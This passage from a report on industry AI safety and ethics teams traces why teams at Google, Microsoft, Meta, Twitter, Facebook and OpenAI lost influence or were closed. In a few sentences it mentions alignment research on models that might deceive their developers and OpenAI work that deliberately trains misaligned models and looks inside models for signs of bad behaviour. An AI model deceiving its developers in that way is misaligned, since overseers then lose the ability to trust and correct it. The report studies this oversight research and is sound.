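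The second barrier was measurement. Technology companies often steer their teams by a "North Star" metric, a headline number such as monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it should slow some activity on its platform to prevent harm. To convince anyone, he needed evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving the activity alone than by slowing it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, so the company kept favouring engagement. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, some engineers also asked whether a passing score was 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

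Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had already tried. Reorganisations especially hurt people without formal authority, because these people rely on personal contacts to get results. One interviewee would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. After a reorganisation, he might have to start again. An integrated researcher can therefore lose influence while keeping the same job and budget, and outsiders would not notice.

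Relying on individuals also put them at risk. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they reacted badly. According to Ali and colleagues, such pressure affected people from marginalised groups most.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain these barriers through decoupling, the gap between policy and practice. When outsiders demand reform, an organisation can gain legitimacy by adopting a policy or creating a department while its main work changes little.

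Decoupling takes two forms. Suppose a company announces that every new model must go through a fairness test. In the first form, teams skip the test, so the practice doesn't match the policy. In the second, which researchers call means-ends decoupling, every team runs the test but launches the model regardless of the result, so the practice matches the policy but doesn't serve its purpose. This second form is harder to detect, because the company can truthfully report that it runs every test it promised. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics work especially prone to it, because the results are hard to measure and its goals differ from the rest of the company's.

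The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues include clear cases of the second form. One team got a fairness measure added to the system its company used to compare product versions, but a team member said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in before a major launch learned that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found.

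Ethics staff generally had more control over finding problems than over fixing them. A measurement rarely interferes with a product team's plans, whereas a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. Many interviewees did not know how product teams had finally weighed their findings. Several did not object. They saw their job as providing information and believed that the decision belonged to product managers, who also had to consider cost and the benefit to users.

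Some isolation from product teams probably makes the problem worse, because a team can't have much influence on managers who don't know it exists. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. That sample is far too small for an estimate.

### How ethics staff gained influence, and what it cost

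The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could seldom give orders, so they looked for arguments that product teams already accepted. Legal compliance was the most effective. Executives could be overruled when a lawyer said that regulation required a change, and some companies set up whole teams to handle documentation or fairness in advertising because of existing or expected rules.

Another argument was that ethics work improves the product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is a worse product, so fixing it serves both ethics and sales. One person Ali and colleagues spoke to rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. For some this was a tactic, but many staff in the later study sincerely saw ethics and quality as the same thing.

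Crises temporarily gave ethics staff more power. During elections or public unrest, product teams accepted changes they would otherwise have resisted. Some results lasted, such as an engineer's emergency method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content, which grew into a broader project.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", which is a first version with just enough features to release. Work could usually go ahead only if it helped with compliance, quality or a crisis. One product manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was practically no way to start work on it. Problems that affected few users also got little support. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic engagement, but the product team resisted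 because it was too small a share of content to affect the team's main metrics.

These staff were trying to raise *p*, the commercial return in the funding rule, because they could not count on leaders to supply enough *v*. This approach works for faults that customers notice or laws cover. Research on how a future model might deceive its developers would be much harder to justify on commercial grounds, at least until a current product showed the problem.

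### What closeness and distance bring

The interviews support half of a simple trade-off, in which teams close to products have more influence but a narrower range of questions, and the reverse is true of separate teams. The evidence about teams close to products is fairly strong. Ethics staff who knew a product team's plans could choose projects based on upcoming risks, while staff without that access might not even learn the launch date. One group could not get a version of a product that behaved like the one customers would use, so it wrote its own programs to collect the data it needed.

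Working closely with product teams also tied ethics staff to the product's timetable. Product teams planned two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. Under time pressure, companies often chose quick fixes, such as blocking a list of words, over changes to the model or its data. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations, and it broke the company's other systems.

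There is less evidence on the effects of distance from products. Interviewees at several companies found much academic research on fairness unusable, partly because it assumed that a company knew its users' race or other characteristics. Researchers who have little contact with products may therefore produce work that product teams cannot use. Separate teams can also lose control of what they study. One person in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team that owned no product and had to look for product teams to work with. That team had studied transparency and explainability until it shifted to legal compliance.

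As in the mixed arrangement, required reviews can give staff influence without their joining a product team. At some companies, reviews of new products began as a voluntary service that ethics staff had to persuade teams to use. Once leaders made the reviews compulsory, product teams expected them and thought about possible harms in advance. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release and schedule the rest for later versions. Product managers still disputed who had the final say.

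None of this made the teams secure. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews, and one said that such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". At one company, after a senior full-time ethics employee lost their job, a colleague was left to continue part of the work as a volunteer, without dedicated staff or money. A test that engineers built into shared software has a better chance of surviving because it can keep running after they leave, though someone still has to act on the results.

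### What later studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the broadest later source, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners lacked staff, time and money, especially at start-ups. But studies since 2023 have described more specialised jobs, routine tests and formal policies, and some practitioners now have documentation among their performance targets. For one of the reviewed studies, Vaast returned in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, who thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

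The review's finding agrees with the three earlier studies but is not fully independent of them, because the review includes the 2019 interviews. The finding also rests mainly on practitioners' accounts of their own work, since 106 of the reviewed studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents.

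Comparable interviews with alignment researchers at frontier developers are hard to find. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews of AI safety and ethics researchers, but it is about obstacles to research with human participants. Alignment researchers could be better placed than ethics staff because they study the company's central technology and some leaders care about long-term risks. But problems in models that do not exist yet are even harder to tie to a launch or a metric, which could leave alignment researchers in a weaker position.

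Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, is closer to what frontier safety teams do. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or were closely involved in that work. It reports that resistance and inertia within organisations weakened the testing, and recommends making testing part of the whole development cycle. This supports the case for early involvement, although only six of the interviewees worked inside technology companies.

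Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 people in product management and surveyed 303 about the responsible use of generative AI. Ethics staff had described product managers as the people in charge, but the managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" who decide ethical questions themselves. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without special backing, but they needed the organisation's support for audits and launch delays. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had clear principles. A survey cannot prove that the leaders' commitment caused the difference, and many respondents worked far from frontier AI. Still, the result suggests that winning over the nearest product manager may not be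 enough for an integrated researcher, because the manager may agree that a launch should wait but lack the power to delay it.

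## What happened to the responsible AI teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter?

Several of the people in those interviews lost their jobs or their teams. The histories of five well-known teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) show how that can happen. Between December 2020 and November 2023, each lost its leaders, lost its staff or stopped being a separate team. Four worked on responsible AI, mainly on current harms such as bias, so their histories are weaker evidence of how companies treat research on future models. The fifth, Facebook's Civic Integrity team, dealt with elections. It worked close to the product, so its history helps test whether that closeness protects safety work.

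### Google: a research team that lost its leaders

Margaret Mitchell formed Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017. Alex Hanna, a member of the team, said in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that it existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not out of generosity by Google. The team had about a dozen members and was part of Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI laboratory. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes it as more independent than Google's other responsible AI teams, which had closer ties to business priorities. Of the five teams, it was the closest to a standalone research group.

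Google's Ethical AI team still changed some products. After its members spoke to a Gmail engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped using gendered pronouns. Google's cloud division adopted the team's "model cards", which describe where a system works well and where it tends to fail. The team also helped persuade Google to restrict a face recognition service to public figures and to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use. But product groups rarely set aside engineers for this work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. When 40 Google employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of large language models, two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Ethical AI.

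The team's leaders lost their jobs after a dispute over a paper on those models. Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Mitchell, wrote the paper with colleagues inside and outside Google. It surveyed known problems with the models, including bias in the training text and the energy that training consumes. In November 2020 an executive told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition period. Google ended her employment at once and called it a resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. Mitchell then ran a script to search her work email for records of alleged discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February.

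Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research, gave the company's reasons in an email printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had allowed one day for a review that required two weeks and had ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias. Google said it fired Mitchell for removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf dispute with the responsible AI teams nearer to products. Gebru had also criticised Google's treatment of women and Black employees, so the paper was probably not the only cause.

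The dismissals hurt Google's reputation, but the leaders did not return. A leading conference on fairness in computing dropped the company as a sponsor, nine Democrats in Congress wrote to its chief executive, and Dean later conceded that Google's standing among people interested in AI ethics had suffered.

Google kept the team but reduced its independence. In February 2021 it put Ethical AI and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who would report to Dean, as Fortune (2021) reported. Research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. In May, Croak promised to double the research staff to 200. According to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Google would not give figures a year later. Hanna, who had left by then, told Tech Brew the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".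 Croak said the teams were still growing.

The enlarged division also had little authority. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, told Tech Brew that groups such as Search and Ads did not have to ask it for reviews, so its staff had to convince them that ethics would improve the product. YouTube and the group that filters explicit search results did request reviews, and Lemoine said both heard from customers when something went wrong.

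Google reorganised this work again in 2024, when it moved responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind. Early that year, it broke up most of Responsible Innovation, a small team that checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. The founder left and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson quoted in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* said the work would continue in a stronger form, but gave no details.

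By February 2026, Google had a formal release process. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and separate reviews for applications. The executives who introduced the report ran Trust and Safety and Google DeepMind's responsibility work. Google later reassigned about 90 responsibility staff to global affairs. The forum can continue without them, but if they supplied much of the evidence for its decisions, someone else will have to do so.

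### Microsoft: from a central team to the product groups

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It belonged to the Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member of Ethics and Society said that colleagues often didn't know how to apply those rules and that the team showed them how.

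In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president who told the team, said in a recorded meeting that the pressure from Microsoft's two top executives to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, and he refused. He also said that the team was "evolving" and that more of the work would happen inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft laid off the remaining members during cuts that affected 10,000 employees.

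Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people who worked on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. The total may therefore have grown even though the team disappeared. But Microsoft gave no headcount, and it included people in product teams without saying how much of their time went to responsible AI.

In one of its last projects, the team found a problem before launch but had to leave the fix to others. The project concerned Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that turns written descriptions into pictures. The team found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. In a memo, it suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in its test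 countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool in response to the concerns.

### Meta: a move into generative AI products

Meta closed one responsible technology team in September 2022 and split up a second 14 months later. The first, Responsible Innovation, was formed in 2018 and had about two dozen members, who helped product teams spot possible harms. Meta said most of the team's members would move to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job, Fortune (2022) reported. The company also said it remained committed to the team's aims.

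Meta's Responsible AI team started in 2019, according to McKay's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*. Its main task was to prevent harm from Meta's AI systems. The team lost some members to layoffs in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and that November Meta divided up the rest. Verdict reported that most joined the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February to develop products, and that the others went to AI infrastructure. It is unclear how many people moved.

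Meta said it made the change to "enhance collaboration and proximity to core product development", as quoted by Computing. Verdict described the change as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Both can be true, since a product group that gains a safety researcher can also assign that person to other engineering work.

Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said former members of its responsible AI team would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Outsiders have had little way to check this, since Meta gave no headcount for its safety teams in its 2026 survey answers.

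### Twitter: an integrated team in a mass layoff

Twitter's Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team studied whether the company's algorithms treated people fairly and which posts they amplified. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, ran a competition that paid outsiders to find bias in an algorithm, according to Gizmodo. In 2020 the team left what TechPoint called Twitter's "research silo" to work alongside product teams as a company priority. Microsoft and Meta later presented the same kind of move as an improvement.

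Twitter's ethics team stopped work shortly before Elon Musk took over the company. Chowdhury said managers had told it "not to rock the boat", ForkLog reported. On November 4, 2022, Twitter dismissed almost half its workforce, about 3,700 people, including the whole ethics team and the human rights team. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, according to The Quint. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, transferred most members of their teams to other groups.

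If Twitter had picked half its employees at random to lay off, a team of ten would have had about a one in a thousand chance of losing everyone, so someone evidently chose to cut the team. But companies do cut whole teams, and the choice may have reflected either hostility to the team's work or a judgement that the service could run without it. Layoffs also reached research with a clearer commercial use. The following week, Meta cut 11,000 jobs, including an entire 50-person team that worked on machine learning infrastructure, VentureBeat reported.

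Musk's AI company, xAI, which took over the platform in 2025, gave the Bloomberg columnist no safety staffing figures.

### Facebook's Civic Integrity team and other product-side staff

If closeness to a product protected safety work, Facebook's Civic Integrity team should have been fairly secure. The Information reported that it had roughly 300 people and took part in decisions about posts by politicians, including Donald Trump. Fortune (2021) reported that the election team Frances Haugen joined as a product manager in 2019 had 200 people, so it may have grown before the 2020 US election. Time reported that former employees and Facebook have said the team fixed some of the platform's problems.

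Civic Integrity's members also took an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", which their leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, often referred to. The team was close to the product but kept a separate identity, so it is an imperfect example of an integrated team.

In December 2020, a month after the election, Facebook dispersed the Civic Integrity team across a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under vice president Guy Rosen. Chakrabarti went on leave. Facebook said the change would share the team's expertise with other teams. Haugen, who later leaked thousands of internal documents, said in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that the company had decided the election had passed without riots and the team was no longer needed. A few weeks later, rioters attacked the US Capitol. Haugen said she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in safety when it closed the team.

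Facebook denied that it had become less vigilant. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) wrote that many emergency measures had stayed in place until the new president took office, and that blaming the riot on how Facebook handled them was absurd. Staff working on safety and security had also grown from 35,000 to more than 40,000. That category is far broader than election work, so it could grow while attention to elections shrank.

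Facebook's election work seems to have shrunk by the 2022 midterms. Its core election team in 2020 had drawn more than 300 people from across the company. By 2022 about 60 people worked mainly on elections and others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. These figures exaggerate the drop because they leave out the part-time work, but people with several projects can more easily put elections aside when something else becomes urgent. Under the funding rule, election work has a high *p* before a major vote, when a failure would be damaging, and a lower *p* afterwards.

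Other product-side staff lost their jobs in the same period. Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules for what people may do on a platform, so their work is part of running the product. Yet after Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut 12,000 jobs, YouTube had just one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide, according to a report excerpted by the Social Science Research Council. The report described similar cuts across the industry. A year later Google was investing more in AI testing within its central Trust and Safety group, so product-side safety was still being funded, but to address different harms.

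### Which teams did closeness protect?

The five teams differed both in their distance from products and in the events that led up to the change.

| Team | Position | What came just before | What happened to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | Research laboratory | Dispute over a paper | Both leaders lost their jobs; the team got a new executive |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society | AI services group, advising designers | Rush to release OpenAI's models, then general layoffs | Most moved within Microsoft; the last seven or so lost their jobs |
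| Meta Responsible AI | Apart from the main product groups | Push into generative AI | Most joined generative AI products |
| Twitter machine learning ethics | Alongside product teams | New owner and general layoffs | All lost their jobs |
| Facebook Civic Integrity | Product side, with its own leader | End of the US election | Joined a larger integrity group |

Only Twitter's team ended entirely through a general layoff. Microsoft moved most of its team elsewhere before cutting the rest in its layoffs, and Meta's layoffs included some members months before the company split up the team. Google's is the only clear case of a conflict over findings. Microsoft's ethics staff and Civic Integrity also worked on contested decisions, which may have weakened support for the teams, but there is no comparable evidence that a particular finding led to either closure.

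Working closely with products did not save any of these teams, though it may have saved some jobs. The best comparison is within Microsoft, because the people there started on the same team and faced the same pressure. The closure in March 2023 affected those who had stayed in the central team, but not those who had moved to product teams in October 2022. This favours integration if the aim is to keep people employed. It is much weaker evidence that their research continued, since a former ethics specialist could have spent the following year on ordinary product work.

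Microsoft also provides evidence against the simple argument that teams closer to products last longer. Its Office of Responsible AI survived the layoffs even though it was further from product design than Ethics and Society. The Office wrote rules for the whole company, which Microsoft still needed after spreading the design work among product teams. Ethics and Society mostly helped people follow those rules, and executives could say that the product teams would now do this themselves.

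## How long did OpenAI's separate safety teams last, and why did they close?

Most of the teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter dealt with harms that products were already causing. Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI ran three standalone teams that looked further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or systems beyond it, and it closed all three. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

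| Team | Purpose | Leader | Size | Lifespan | Where members went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 25 at closure, after both leaders had resigned | July 2023 to May 2024, about 10 months | Other research teams at OpenAI; Leike joined Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | Help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI | Miles Brundage | Not public | Start unclear; closed October 2024 | Economists to the new chief economist, others to various teams; about half left OpenAI |
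| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026, about 16 months | Other teams at OpenAI; Achiam became chief futurist |

The work was older than these lifespans suggest. Leike already led an alignment team at OpenAI, and most of its members joined Superalignment, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Rosie Campbell joined AGI Readiness in 2021, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The group may have had another name then, since Brundage used to be head of policy research.

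### What OpenAI promised and what the team received

Superalignment's plan depended on computing power. OpenAI expected future systems to become too capable for people to supervise through feedback, so the team set out to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research and run it on a very large scale. To test its methods, the team planned to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether it could detect the misalignment.

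In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" but gave no schedule. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units. The team might have expected 20 units every year, 5 units every year, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth. The promise also excluded compute OpenAI bought later. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20 units would be 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth.

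All six people Kahn interviewed said the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and Superalignment received its share through that process, like any other team. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, but leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

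The New Yorker reported a more precise figure in 2026. According to a summary by Tech Brew, it found that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI was keeping its promise only under the interpretation that let it provide most of the compute in the fourth year.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions but replied to five senators. In a US Senate letter (2024), they had asked whether the company would honour its promise of compute for safety work and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon answered that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team, but did not say how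 much it had used. Chief executive Sam Altman repeated the pledge in public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

Kwon had a point about the wording, since OpenAI had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligent systems, and had described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to this. If it later counted the work on current models towards the 20%, the promise became much easier to keep. Without spending figures, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

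Later court testimony adds little about the compute. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, and the case went to trial in 2026. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", but its account of the testimony does not mention the 20%. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle how much compute the team received, because Musk's main claim was that OpenAI had broken commitments made to him as a donor.

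### A reserved budget with nobody to enforce it

OpenAI's leaders had promised Superalignment compute, but they also divided up the compute each quarter, so the team still had to compete for it. When a product or a new model needed chips, the leaders could delay the team's share without asking anyone.

The funding rule used earlier can show what an enforcer would add. Under strong pressure, leaders cut the hypothetical standalone project because it was worth 13 to them and they needed 14. Suppose they had promised the money in advance and would lose 5 in reputation if people found out they had broken the promise. With a 10% chance of discovery, the promise adds only 0.5 to the project's value, and they still cut it. If an outside auditor checks the spending every quarter and the chance rises to 90%, the promise adds 4.5, and they keep the project.

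OpenAI was unlikely to be caught breaking its promise, because nobody had defined the 20% and so no single quarterly budget clearly fell short. Speaking out was also risky, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Altman said he had not known that the agreements allowed OpenAI to take back shares, and that the company had never done so. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI said it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

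Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, came closest to being someone inside OpenAI who could enforce the compute promise. According to Kahn's sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board. He formally remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. For about six months, Superalignment therefore had no senior executive to insist that OpenAI provide the compute it had publicly promised.

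A stronger promise would have set an amount for each quarter and required OpenAI to give the spending figures to someone who did not report to Altman. That person would also have needed a way to make management comply, such as the right to publish any shortfall.

### Why people left in 2024

Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left. In posts quoted by BTW Media, he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

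Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and thought that experience with real models could guide their next steps. Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. This is a reasonable argument for integrated research, since methods untested on real models may not work, but the shift also meant less of the work that OpenAI had founded Superalignment to do.

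Brundage, who announced his departure that October, was less critical of the company. He wanted more independence and thought people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he also objected to limits on what he could publish. He accepted that a company needs some limits but thought OpenAI's had become too restrictive. His team seems to have lost much of its freedom to publish while it was still separate.

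Brundage's job had also narrowed over the years, from testing methods and a range of policy questions to AGI alone. Meyer suggests that losing the economists to the new chief economist may have finally led him to leave, but Brundage did not give that as a reason. He seems to have left on good terms. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his later work, and he still encouraged people to work there.

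Other staff had been leaving throughout the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August, a loss of nearly half (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder, who went to Anthropic. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". Like Brundage, he saw growing restrictions on publishing, which he attributed to the company's communications and lobbying staff.

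The estimate is rough because Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he made it, and he decided who counted as working on AGI safety. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when it closed, so a total of 30 probably reflects a narrow definition. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but offered no other count. There is little doubt that the number fell, because Goldman named ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI was also hiring quickly at the time, so AGI safety's share of the staff fell by more than half.

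### Where the work went

OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for no longer keeping them "cloistered", but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the researchers had joined teams where they could do similar work. He was a critic of the company, so his account is fairly good evidence that part of the research continued.

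OpenAI's later papers also suggest that some of Superalignment's work continued after the team closed. In a 2025 study of models trained on insecure code, OpenAI used two methods from the team's plan, looking for signs of bad behaviour inside models and deliberately training misaligned ones. That study concerned a problem in current models, and there is no similar evidence that the plan for an automated alignment researcher remained a priority. Some of the knowledge also left with Leike and Schulman, who could use it at Anthropic.

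The best evidence from OpenAI's side is the trial testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, and that other teams had taken on some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge). The teams he listed included an alignment team and the Preparedness team, which handles OpenAI's safety framework. Two hundred people would be about 4% of a total staff of roughly 4,500. That number can't be compared with Kokotajlo's 16, because it includes people who build guardrails, write rules for the models' behaviour or investigate misuse.

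OpenAI set up Kolter's committee in May 2024, the month it closed Superalignment, to make recommendations on safety decisions. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. Superalignment had been a research team with no known power of that kind, so OpenAI may have gained a check on its releases while losing a long-range research programme.

What happened to the AGI Readiness team is harder to trace. Its economists moved together to work under the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage told colleagues in his farewell message that some other projects would go to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. Campbell testified that OpenAI let members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none where she could continue the work she wanted to do, according to Piedmont Exedra. She resigned and said that about half the team had also chosen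 to leave, Business Insider reported in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

The projects that went to Mission Alignment had to move again about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven employees went to other teams. At the trial, Achiam described the job of chief futurist as thinking about AI's effects on society, the economy and security, which overlaps with what AGI Readiness studied. OpenAI still has someone assigned to these questions, but it is unclear whether Achiam has staff or a budget for them.

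OpenAI has not made its safety work easy to trace. It declined to tell TechCrunch about its current approach to AGI alignment. Tech Brew reported that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognised the term, since Kolter described an alignment team a few weeks later.

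### Distance, the board crisis, departures or size?

All three teams were distant from products, and Campbell testified that OpenAI became more "product-focused" during her time there. Distance from products is therefore a plausible cause of all three closures, but it is hard to test without a similar team that worked on products. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o offers a partial comparison. Meyer reported that staff had just nine days to test this model for safety before its launch in May 2024, the month Superalignment closed. The testing continued because it was part of the launch. Competitive pressure seems to have hurt both kinds of work, although only the separate team was closed.

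The board crisis probably made things worse for Superalignment. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew after the crisis, while another said the team had been short from the start. If both accounts are right, competing demands for chips caused the original shortage, and Sutskever's loss of influence removed the best chance of correcting it. In the funding rule's terms, *h* was already high and then *v* fell. The crisis is a weaker explanation for the closure of AGI Readiness, which lasted 11 months after it, and weaker still for that of Mission Alignment, which Altman announced ten months after returning as chief executive.

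Superalignment and AGI Readiness each ended around the time a leader left. Leike left Superalignment partly because it lacked resources, so his exit was a result of the team's weakness as well as a cause of its closure. Brundage announced his resignation and the end of AGI Readiness together, and his account does not make clear which was decided first. Mission Alignment closed even though its leader, Achiam, stayed at the company.

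The teams' small size made them easier to close. A company can reassign seven people in a few weeks, and even 25 is not many for a large research organisation. But size does not explain why leaders refused Superalignment's requests for chips, and a team may be small because leaders never gave it priority.

Some of these changes may also have been routine. Meyer notes that fast-growing technology companies commonly hire senior managers who take over parts of an early employee's job, as happened to Brundage. Mission Alignment fits this explanation best, since there is no report of a dispute over its work or budget, and OpenAI found other jobs for all seven members. The explanation is weakest for Superalignment, whose shortage of compute began months before OpenAI reorganised anything.

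## What happened when OpenAI moved safety work into its research organisation?

After closing its three long-range teams, OpenAI moved its remaining safety teams into the research organisation in July 2026. According to WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems since 2024, left at the end of the month, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a post in the aidatumpoint newsletter.

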